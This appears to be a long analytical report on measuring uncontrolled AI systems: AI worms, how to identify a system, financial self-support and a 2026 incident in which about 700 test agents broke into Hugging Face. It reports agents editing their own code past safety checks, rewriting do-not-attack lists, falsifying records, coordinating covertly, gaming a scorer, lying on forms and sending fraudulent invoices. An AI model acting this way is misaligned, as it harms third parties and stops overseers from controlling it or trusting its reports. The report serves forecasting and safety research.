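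Servers are a less reliable way to identify a botnet than code, because operators change them often. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a botnet that finds its servers through four words in a poem. The operators had changed the words 11 times. An observer who identified botnets only by their servers could have counted this one as 12 separate botnets.

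Code is also a less reliable guide to an AI worm, because the worm devises its attacks as it goes. Guan and colleagues' worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. The research group wrote on its website, CleverHans, that it wanted to test the common belief that small, free models were too weak to be a serious threat.

Much of the worm's ability came from its harness, which divides an attack into eight phases, from finding machines on the network to starting a new copy. In each phase, separate calls to the model draft a plan, check it against earlier failures, take one action, summarise the result and judge whether the agent is making progress. After repeated failures, the agent drops its theory of the machine's weakness and tries a different one. The copies share the passwords they find and reserve targets so that no two attack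 the same machine.

The agents correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts, but only about a third of attempts ended with full control. The worm made up for this by trying again. The agents took control of one server in all 15 attempts and of another in only 1 of 54. When they gained control, they started a working copy 88 per cent of the time. They succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against the three flaws published after the model's training. Reaching half of the network took about five days, which is slow for a worm and would give defenders some time to respond.

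Patching one flaw stops a conventional worm that relies on it, but would have closed only one of this worm's routes. This is presumably why Page (2026) is headlined *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, although Page also notes that not all experts think people should panic. The test network also had no active defences, which made the worm's task easier than on most real networks.

*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) also says in its headline that the worm "learns as it spreads". The worm learns through its shared notes and passwords, but the model's weights never changed. Its code sometimes changed, although the researchers had not asked the worm to modify itself. On several occasions, an agent edited the worm's program after a safety check had stopped a new copy from starting. Agents also rewrote a list of machines that the worm was supposed to leave alone.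 The outer containment, which ran on computers the agents couldn't reach, held throughout.

A worm that can rewrite its own program can also change what it reports, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone. They also inspected every machine from outside and counted an infection only when the inspection and the logs agreed. Investigators of a real outbreak would need to be just as careful with any count that depends on the AI's own records.

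Defenders could still have recognised this particular worm. The researchers deliberately built in no concealment, and it behaved consistently enough on the network for monitoring tools to look for it. They warn that a future worm might not behave so consistently.

### What makes a survivor the same system

The most obvious way to identify an AI system is by its weights, which are also the easiest thing to check if investigators have the files. Identical files produce identical digital fingerprints. But a match proves little if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the same file. A mismatch can also mislead, because compressing a model to fit a smaller GPU changes the file but leaves the model's behaviour much the same.

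When Claude and GPT models installed Qwen in the trials by Air and colleagues, the new agent had the original's prompt and harness but not its weights. The hijacking agent that Symantec caught in October 2026, which Fadilpašić describes as recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation, is even harder to classify because the model doing its planning could change whenever it found another exposed server. If weights defined the system, each change of model would have made it a new agent, even though its instructions, tools and operators stayed the same.

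Memory is better evidence that two copies are related. If two servers hold the same private notes, one set was almost certainly copied from the other, or both from a common source. Memory can also affect what a system can do. In Anthropic's study, notes helped later copies succeed, and the agent that Guan and colleagues missed regrew the worm quickly because it remembered the passwords. If it had lost the passwords but kept its harness and instructions, it would probably have attacked the same machines more slowly, and no defender would have called it a different worm. Copies can therefore be related even if they don't share memory.

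Cloud accounts and wallets have the advantage that companies already keep records of them, but whether they identify a system depends on how somebody set it up. Qu and colleagues' shared-wallet arrangement would link every copy to the same funds. If each copy had its own wallet, a parent and its offspring might have no account in common after the first payment. An account can also outlast the system that opened it. If a thief stole an agent's wallet key and kept spending, the payment records might look much the same after the agent had gone.

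The remaining way to identify a system is by its aim, which is probably what many people have in mind when they ask whether a dangerous AI is still out there. An aim alone is not enough, because unrelated systems can share one. In 2026, for example, several unconnected groups hijacked exposed models to get free computing power. Aims are also hard to observe unless somebody captures the agent's instructions, as Symantec did. Qu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering only agents whose top-level goals stay fixed. Even so, they warn that an agent built to earn money legally might drift into crime if crime paid better. Its aim would be the same, but investigators who saw only its behaviour might think they had found a different agent. If an agent could also rewrite its goals, it might change its aim but keep its weights, notes and accounts, and it would still be the system that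 defenders had failed to stop.

Descent is a better test than any of these for deciding whether a takedown worked. A survivor counts as the same system if it belongs to the same lineage and no person restarted it. Weights, notes and accounts are then evidence of descent, as are server logs that record what started each copy. One odd result is that a Qwen agent that Claude had installed would belong to the same system as Claude. That is right for judging whether a shutdown succeeded but wrong for judging whether Claude's weights had leaked. The second wave in Guan and colleagues' network counts as the original worm, whereas the Emotet of November 2021 counts as a new botnet because somebody built it from old code.

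## Financial self-support

An AI system on rented servers stops when nobody pays its bills, so its ability to pay them itself may matter more to its survival than the number of copies it has. Malware researchers also measure money, mainly the ransoms that criminals collect, but the malware needs no income because it runs on computers its victims pay for.

### Ransom payments on public blockchains

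Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Most victims who pay use cryptocurrency, which leaves a record on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. Anyone can read the amount, the date and the two addresses, but not the names of the people behind them. Tracing companies work out which addresses belong to criminals and add up what those addresses have received. The totals rise for years afterwards as the companies identify more addresses.

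The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the tracing company Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 and expected that figure to reach $900 million. Chainalysis had already raised its 2024 estimate from $813 million to $892 million, so the reported 8 per cent drop compares a first estimate with a revised one. Comparing the two first estimates, or the revised 2024 figure with the expected $900 million, gives a rise of about 1 per cent. A forecasting question on whether payments fell in 2025 could therefore resolve either way, depending on when someone checked.

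Broader totals can change much more. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) puts all illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2023 at $46.1 billion, up from the $24.2 billion estimated a year earlier. Totals also depend on who is counting. The FBI put losses from cryptocurrency scams in 2024 at $16.6 billion, which Thomson Reuters notes was 67 per cent above Chainalysis's estimate, because the FBI counts what victims report and tracing companies count what they can prove on the blockchain. For ransomware, the US Treasury's financial crime unit relies on reports filed under bank secrecy law. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) gives that unit's figure for 2023 as $1.1 billion, up 77 per cent in a year, while reported incidents rose by only 25 per cent.

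Income is also a bad guide to how far ransomware has spread. In 2025, the number of attacks that gangs claimed grew by half, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28 per cent. If no victims paid, the gangs would have no income, but the malware would still be on the victims' machines. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines years after its operators had abandoned it.

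### What counts as self-support

An AI system supports itself if it meets its running costs from money that it obtained and controls. This corresponds roughly to the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe. It can be measured as a ratio over a stated period:

self-support ratio = money obtained from others / running costs

The system supports itself if the ratio is at least 1. Running costs include servers, fees for any hosted model, and anything the system buys to earn money, such as advertising. Stolen money counts as income because it can also pay for these costs.

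A system's starting money doesn't count, and neither do gifts from whoever set it up. Otherwise a large initial balance could hide a complete lack of income. An agent with $10,000, costs of $2 an hour and no customers would keep running for 5,000 hours, or almost seven months.

An agent controls its money when nobody else can take it back or block the agent from spending it. If the developer can empty the agent's wallet, the agent may earn enough to cover its costs but still depends on the developer's consent. An agent that uses its owner's bank account likewise depends on the owner's consent.

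### The cost of one copy and the growth rate

An 80-gigabyte A100, an older data-centre GPU, should have enough memory to run the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments. If it rents for $1 to $2 an hour, running one copy continuously costs about $8,800 to $17,500 a year.

These sums are small compared with the ransomware figures. The $79 million that Chainalysis added to its 2024 estimate would rent about 4,500 A100s for a year at the higher price. An AI system that collected ransoms could therefore fund itself many times over without noticeably changing the total.

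A system that earns more than it spends can use the surplus to start more copies. Let *s* be each copy's surplus per hour after all its costs, and *K* the cost of starting another copy. If the system reinvests everything, the number of copies grows at a rate of *s*/*K* per hour, and

doubling time = ln 2 × *K* / *s*

Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour and each new one needs a month's rent in advance, so *K* is 730 × $2, or $1,460. With a surplus of $1 an hour, the doubling time is 0.69 × 1,460 hours, or about 42 days. The first doubling takes longer, because a single copy needs 61 days to save $1,460. The copies then pool their savings, and the system reaches 1,000 copies about 15 months after the first copy starts.

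Mirai doubled about 800 times as fast. But outbreak monitors would not detect any of these ten doublings, because an AI that grows by renting servers appears only as new customers in a cloud company's records.

The doubling time depends heavily on the surplus. At 10 cents an hour, it would be about 14 months. If the surplus is negative, the system shrinks as its money runs out. The formula also holds only if the thousandth copy earns as much as the first, which is unlikely if all copies sell the same service to the same customers.

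### Getting accounts and computing power

An agent has to open accounts before it can rent anything, and many companies check a customer's identity first. RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) set of replication tests, includes simplified versions of this step. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rise in success from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 on 11 of the 20 tests, which include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Only two models had scored above 60 per cent by summer 2025.

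Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 per cent success rate on each of four steps, and one attempt at each, has a 13 per cent chance of completing all four.

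Those results are more than a year old, and the relative difficulty of the steps has partly reversed. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could break into a weakly protected machine and install a working copy of another model in most of Palisade's trials. Obtaining money looked relatively easy in simplified tests but has proved difficult with real customers.

It is harder to judge whether models can pass identity checks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably pass the checks needed to get cloud computing. Yet their chart of AISI's 2025 results shows high scores for obtaining computing power. Both can be true, because a model can do well on most tasks in a category and still fail the one the others depend on. But the chart covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were several generations old by December 2026. The business tests of 2026 don't show whether newer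 models can pass the checks, because the organisers usually supplied the bank accounts.

### From simulated customers to real ones

Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, reported in *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. In one of its projects, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried again with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and revised instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the newer models and better tools made the shop profitable. But the shop's customers worked in the building, so the agent didn't have to find them.

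Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* also simulates the customers. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's description of *Vending-Bench 2* lists difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515, or $1.77 an hour over the year. If the money were real, that would cover renting an A100 at most prices in the assumed range.

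Agents have done much worse when they had to find buyers themselves. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* described an agent that had 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app. The agent started with $350, a computer, a bank account and unlimited tokens. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The total loss was $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

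The follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing, used about $2,800 of model time and spent another $360 on purchases. The model time alone came to $5.56 an hour per agent, well above the assumed price of an A100, even though almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the experiment.

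An agent in Poland had a smaller bill to cover, about $10 a day for its server. The proposal *Can an AI agent pay for itself* describes how the agent's owner gave it the server and 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency worth a dollar a unit, in August 2026. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned $1.11. The owner calls this roughly 125 times too little, but a month at $10 a day is $300, or about 270 times what the agent earned. Its self-support ratio was 0.4 per cent.

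The quality of the agent's work doesn't seem to have been the main problem. It submitted 50 entries for bounties, which are prizes for completing a task. None was rejected, and two came first, one against 128 people. The owner also counted sales on x402, a payment network for AI agents. Its 15,155 listings had total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days, and a single gift card service accounted for 68 per cent of that. The remaining $10,000 or so would rent seven A100 GPUs for a month at $2 an hour each, so a market of that size could not support a population of agents selling to one another.

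This evidence comes from one person, who was asking for money to continue the project and admits that a better agent might have earned more. But the wallet and listings are public, so others can check the main figures.

### The café and the fifteen businesses

The longest of these tests is a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages it, and human baristas do the physical work. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

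Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café takes in. The organisers hoped that the early losses were mostly setup costs, but seven months after the opening, that explanation looks weak.

Andon Labs published its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents had to think of something to sell and find customers without human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

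| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending, without computing | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said the model had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. Doing nothing is a good strategy only if computing is free. An agent that paid $2 an hour for its own server would have lost $154 over the 77 hours, even with no other spending. An earlier version of Astra had led the vending simulation, so success in that simulation is weak evidence that a model can earn real money.

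Claude came closer to supporting itself than its second place suggests. Its most promising business, which sold energy-code reports to builders, took in $316 and spent about $450, a self-support ratio of 0.70 before computing costs and about 0.52 with a $2 server included. Every sale on MMM-Bench came through Google Ads, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, leaving Claude's five businesses about $70 short of their $1,711 in spending. This estimate assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil, but it supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close.

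The test lasted only three days, so a few large orders could have changed the ranking. It also used models that run only on servers their developers control. To support itself outside any developer's control, an agent would need to earn as much using an open-weight model.

These tests may also understate how easily an agent could support itself if it ignored their rules. In Bottleneck Labs' second experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately, but if the recipients had paid just 4 per cent of that amount, it would have covered the average agent's costs for the 72 hours. However, fraud, unlike honest work, has victims who can alert defenders. One recipient of another agent's spam complained in public, and Qwen had turned to invoices because email companies had blocked its messages.

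MMM-Bench also provides limited evidence about identity checks. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, whereas Claude refused to enter one because it would be "a false statement about identity". This shows that a model's willingness to lie can matter as well as its ability. It doesn't show that Gemini could open a bank account, because passing a document check is much harder than typing a date into a form.

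### Money as an observable

Money easily meets the unit condition, since two observers with full records should agree on what a system earned and spent. It is harder to obtain both figures for the ratio. The Polish agent's wallet is public and shows that the balance rose by 5 per cent in a month, which looks like a small profit, but it omits the server bill, which the owner paid separately. Bank records name the account holder but are not public.

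Even a complete blockchain record doesn't show who is behind a payment. In *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), the writer claims to be an agent built on Claude that received a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency from an anonymous friend. It was supposed to cover its costs or eventually shut down, and after 12 days it had earned nothing. If the friend had kept sending small sums from different addresses, the wallet would have looked like that of an agent with several paying customers. Observers might then conclude that the agent was self-supporting when a person was funding it and perhaps also giving it orders.

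The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent is under control because someone else pays its bills. Suppose a company forgets about an agent but keeps paying for its server automatically with a corporate card. The agent has no income, so it looks completely dependent by the financial measure, even though nobody is directing it. The company could stop the agent by ending the payments, but only if it remembered that the agent exists.

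An AI that steals computing power doesn't need income. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had caught an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training. Somebody else paid for the computers it ran on, so anything it mined would have been surplus. An AI on hacked machines doesn't pay for its computers either, whether or not it also mines. The hijacking agent of October 2026 had instructions to mine. A self-support ratio is therefore informative for systems that rent their servers but almost useless for those that steal them.

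For rented systems, the ratio is also weak under the distortion condition, because transfers between two wallets belonging to the same system look like revenue unless an investigator links the wallets. Tracing companies face a similar problem with ransomware gangs, but they can start from the addresses that victims paid. A satisfied customer of an AI agent has no reason to report the agent's address.

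Once investigators have identified a wallet and the servers it pays for, they can use the financial record to reconstruct past income, measure new income, and estimate how long the system would last if the income stopped. With $5,000 left, one server costing $2 an hour would run for about 104 days, and ten such servers would run for just over ten days.

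## Goal pursuit and the absence of a human in charge

Investigators can learn from bank records and server logs how an agent funds itself, but they may not learn whether anyone is directing it. Malware researchers seldom had to ask this about a botnet. It served its operator's aim, such as sending spam or stealing bank passwords, and researchers could usually work out that aim from the botnet's code and the orders it received. Their metrics therefore don't cover intent. This is a problem for measuring AI systems, which might be following a criminal's orders or acting without orders from anyone.

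### The argument from intent

The argument that malware metrics are insufficient has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system is out of control only if nobody directs it and it continues against the wishes of those entitled to stop it.
2. A count or a growth rate is the same whether a criminal runs the system or nobody does.
3. Therefore, no count or rate shows that a system is out of control.

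Premise 1 combines two conditions, and software often meets one without the other.

| | Those entitled to stop it can do so | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs it | An AI agent doing its job | A botnet whose operator is at large |
| Nobody directs it | An agent that its company has forgotten | Conficker after its operators left |

Of these four, only the abandoned Conficker botnet meets both conditions. Some people would also call the criminal's botnet out of control, so premise 1 is partly a choice of definition. This choice is sensible for forecasting because the remedies differ. Police can arrest an operator and perhaps obtain the keys to the botnet, but they can't do this when there is no operator.

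A worm that nobody can stop is out of control even though it has no goals. This example refutes any version of the argument that includes goal pursuit in the definition of being out of control. It does not affect Premise 1, which concerns what people can do and would apply equally to a system with no goals.

The absence of a human director is part of what makes an AI system uncontrolled, while goal pursuit can affect how hard the system is to stop. Conficker repeated the same routine for years, so researchers could describe its decline with a single percentage. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built tried a different attack when one failed. A system that pursues a goal may respond to a takedown in ways that its earlier figures don't predict.

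Premise 2 is nearly right for a single reading. A sinkhole would have recorded about the same number of Conficker machines on the day before the operators gave up as on the day after. But a series of readings can contain some evidence of direction. If every machine in a botnet goes quiet in the same minute, somebody probably sent an order. The value of any reading as evidence depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other:

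odds after = odds before × P(reading if nobody directs it) / P(reading if somebody does)

Under Premise 2, this last ratio is 1 for every count and rate, so no reading changes the odds. The ratio is probably close to 1 for "10,000 machines infected", but it is well above 1 for a botnet that keeps changing its methods after police have arrested its only known operator. The starting odds also matter. If 1 in 1,000 AI intrusions has no human director, a sign ten times as common in undirected cases raises the probability that an intrusion is undirected to only about 1 per cent.

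Counts and rates can therefore contribute to a case for loss of control, but they are unlikely to establish it on their own. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good test of this because two companies had records of the same attack, one from its source and the other from its target.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had taken many thousands of actions, but assumed an attacker was behind the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a hacking test. Its post referred to "an AI agent" and named two kinds of model, so readers could easily picture just one or two agents.

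Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave much larger numbers in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with the "one or two agents" of earlier accounts and says they attacked over six days. The attack ran from about 11 to 13 July, however. The six-day figure fits the message board, which was active from 8 to 13 July within the period the investigators studied.

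In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and some agents had large enough budgets to run for days. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

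OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but in May, agents in training started leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders traced the activity to the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages before the leaders of the response understood their significance.

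Testing resumed on 7 July. The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check. In July, OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. In both explanations, the agents were apparently trying to get a higher test score, but the attack did not raise it.

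On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, an agent got into the company's servers, and others quickly joined. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

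At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended them, because agents that had started at different times are unlikely to run out of budget together. They do not know what the process was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents continued to break into OpenAI's research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to stop the test. By then, agents running a different internal model had picked up access that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the main model's family and locked its weights by 23 July, and it ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July, so even a developer with full authority over its own servers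 took ten days to find everything it wanted to stop.

### Agents that took orders from each other

OpenAI describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' aim, to learn how OpenAI graded its own test, is good evidence for this. OpenAI's staff had no need to break into another company to get that information, and an ordinary criminal would have had little interest in it.

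The agents did, however, direct one another. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace a detail OpenAI redacted) sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it doubted it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

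This makes command-and-control traffic, a standard kind of malware evidence, much less useful. When researchers find infected machines receiving orders from a command-and-control server, they can normally infer that a person is sending them. Hugging Face reported that this attack also used command-and-control, staged on public services. Anyone who had intercepted the "GO" message, which had a sender, a recipient and a deadline, would reasonably have read it as an operator's order, but no person had sent it.

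The incident clearly meets the first condition of premise 1. People launched the agents and set their tasks, but nobody directed the attack, and the test's instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw.

The incident meets the second condition only weakly. Hugging Face was entitled to remove the agents from its servers and did so within days. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not know about the attack. The rebuild in early July came closest to a failed takedown, since the message board reappeared within three days. But OpenAI staff had launched the new agents, and the main model had been in training while the earlier board existed. Under the test of descent used for takedowns, this was a restart by people. The incident therefore belongs with the forgotten agent in the table, because nobody was directing the software but its owner could still stop it.

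### What the investigators could see

Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log recorded what the agents had done, but not which model they ran on or whether anyone was in charge. The company suggested that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

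OpenAI knew even less at that point. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach.

The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account in its investigation. These matches were strong evidence of where the attack came from, but they would have looked the same if an OpenAI employee had ordered it.

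The evidence that nobody had ordered it came mainly from the agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. By tracing a sample of messages, they estimated that their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

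Their access had limits that matter for judging intent. They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could redact what they published, although they say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read.

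Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. The finding that no human directed the attack is still convincing, because hundreds of transcripts would have to be misleading in the same direction for it to be wrong. However, no outsider could have reached this finding without OpenAI's cooperation.

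The incident supports the weakened form of premise 2. Hugging Face's 17,000 events were the same in August as in July, when the company still thought an attacker was behind them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI also changed its interpretation. It first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

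The series of readings was somewhat more informative than the total, because the sudden drop at 01:30 on 12 July suggests that something outside the agents could stop them. The drop doesn't show whether a person stopped them deliberately.

### Instructed, prompted and spontaneous behaviour

Whether an AI would act without a human directing it depends partly on its propensity, meaning how often it does something when it is able to. Studies of propensity are easy to misread because they differ in what people asked the model to do. Behaviour is instructed if a person asks for it, prompted if a person doesn't ask for it but supplies a goal or pressure that makes it attractive, and spontaneous if a person does neither.

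| Evidence | What people asked for | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's trials, 2026 | Break in and install a copy | Working copies on other machines | Instructed |
| Fudan University, 2025 | Survive | 11 of 32 models copied themselves | Prompted |
| "Agent Matrix" study, 2025 | Work under operational pressure | More than half of the models tried to replicate | Prompted |
| AISI, December 2025 | No request to replicate | No attempts | Spontaneous |
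| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Solve hacking tasks in a set way | About 700 agents attacked another company | Disputable |

The title of the Fudan study says that AI systems replicated "with no human intervention". The models did make the copies without help, but people had written the prompt, and a model told to survive has an obvious reason to copy itself. The result therefore shows that about a third of the models will copy themselves when given a goal that few companies would set, though a malicious or careless person could set it.

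The "Agent Matrix" study, by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use, since companies give agents demanding jobs and access to computing clusters. An agent in that position may start more copies just to handle the load, as an engineer might start more servers. Replication under pressure is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to control than it first appears. It would become a problem if the agent kept adding copies that the job didn't need, or if nobody could tell it to stop.

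AISI's result is the most reassuring. Success on its replication tests rose twelvefold in two years with no visible change in propensity, so a forecaster cannot use one to estimate the other.

Finding no attempts does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something on any one run. An evaluator who watches 300 runs has a 97 per cent chance of never seeing it. If a company launches 30,000 agents, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will do it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test.

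A single agent may be enough to start a group effort. The main message board began when one agent asked for help, and hundreds of others found it and joined in. To estimate the risk from a large group, a forecaster needs to know how often an agent starts such an effort and what share of the others follow. Tests on isolated agents can't measure that share, which was over 90 per cent once the attack on Hugging Face was under way.

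This also makes the incident hard to classify. The agent that opened the board acted spontaneously, in that nobody had asked it to contact others, although an impossible task and a large budget put it under pressure. Many later agents were following instructions from other agents. For loss of control, the useful distinction is whether a person gave the instruction. None of this was replication, because the models apparently never left OpenAI's servers.

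Propensity also depends on the harness and system prompt as well as the weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. A model that has escaped its developer may be running in a completely different harness, so the lower rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Training also affects propensity. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model.

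### Outward signs and how people could fake them

Investigators without transcripts must rely on what a system does in public. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which lists 12 observable traces of AI systems outside human control. They published it on 23 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and noted that they could not check their framework against a confirmed case. They rated round-the-clock activity as a poor sign because it is easy to imitate. One interviewee, a software engineer, considered it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people.

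Telling an agent from a person doesn't show whether a person directs the agent. A more useful sign on their list is a mismatch between ability and aim, such as government-level hacking skill applied to something trivial. The July attack fits well, since the agents used previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems to find out how a test was marked. But Hugging Face's first disclosure described only the skill, and the trivial aim became public after OpenAI had identified its agents.

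The timing of an agent's actions can also help. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. The agents' software woke them on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should have posted at fairly regular intervals. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

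Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 12 and 3 hours have the same average but a CV of about 1.2, which suggests that somebody was prompting the agent at irregular times. Li counted agents with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CV above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as under human influence. The other 29.9 per cent were unclear.

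A forum outage of about 44 hours provided a partial check, because every agent then had to log in again, which generally required its owner's help. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. We would expect this if attentive owners were directing the irregular accounts. It does not prove that nobody was directing the regular ones, because their owners may have taken longer to notice the outage.

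The forum also shows how easily people can pass as undirected AI. Posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or declared hostility to humanity attracted worldwide attention. Li traced six such viral phenomena and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent, while four started with accounts whose timing was irregular. A security flaw let people post directly as any agent. Security researchers found that the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 human accounts.

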